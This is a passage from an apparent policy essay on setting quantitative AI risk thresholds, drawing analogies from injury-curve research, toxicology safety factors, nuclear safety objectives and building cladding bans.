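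Empirical curves are more promising, because researchers built the head injury curve from tests on cadavers, which were close enough to living people to be useful, rather than from road deaths. For AI, the nearest equivalent is a proxy task with an observable result, such as growing cells or breaking into a simulated network. The trial by Hong and colleagues gives roughly one point on such a curve, since its participants all had access to a similar set of strong models. A full curve would need several trials with models of different strength, and each would probably have to be larger than the first because so few people in either group finished. Cybersecurity is the easier place to start, because evaluators can repeat simulated attacks cheaply and compare some of the results with real incidents.

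Even a good curve would describe only the people and conditions tested. The air bag deaths are a reason to include more than one kind of user in the trials from the start.

Safety factors need less evidence, but a developer can't set a limit by dividing a benchmark score by 10, because scores aren't proportional to ability in the way that doses are proportional to exposure. Dividing a score of 70% on a multiple-choice test by 10 gives 7%, well below the 25% a model would get by guessing among four answers. A factor makes more sense for a quantity such as the cost of an attack. If a company thinks a tenfold reduction in cost would be intolerable, it could act at a twofold reduction. The World Health Organization's approach of splitting a factor into parts could also help, with one part for better elicitation after release and another for differences between testers and real attackers. Developers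 can already measure the first by retesting old models with new techniques, but the second would be a guess, much as the original factor of 100 was.

Regulators could restate a vague AI threshold as a number today, since setting the nuclear objectives required only ordinary death statistics. But copying those objectives directly would be a mistake, because they limit the risk to an average individual, which works for a plant with a limited number of neighbours. Applied to 8 billion people, a yearly risk of 5 in 10 million allows 4,000 expected deaths a year. A 4% chance each year of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people would cause the same number of expected deaths, and hardly anyone would call that risk insignificant.

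The nuclear regulators' advisers addressed part of this problem in a 1980 proposal, which counted one accident with many early deaths as worse than many accidents with one or two deaths each. It did this by raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2, so an accident that killed 1,000 people would have counted as about 4,000 deaths. The 1986 objectives did not include this weighting. An AI risk threshold should probably include a similar weighting or limit the probability of a catastrophe directly. Either way, evaluators would have to show that a model meets the limit using risk estimates far less certain than those for reactors. Reactor analysts have had few severe accidents to learn from, but they have long records of how often pumps and valves fail.

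A ban requires few of these estimates. The government could ban polyethylene cores without knowing how often cladding fires happen, because it knew that the cores burn and that safer panels were available. AI capabilities rarely have such a clear physical measure, and training compute is only a loose proxy for them. A regulator could more easily ban particular ways of releasing a model, such as publishing its weights when tests have not ruled out help with biological weapons, because an inspector can see whether the weights are public. This rule would block some harmless models, as the cladding ban blocks some safe walls. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how much people would lose without those models.

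Some of the most useful corrections in these cases, including the benchmark dose, the better-specified crash dummy and the default in pesticide law, did not require records of harm. In England, the official responsible for Approved Document B could have said in 2014 whether "filler material" included the core of a panel. A company that writes an AI threshold can likewise say what its terms cover whenever someone asks.
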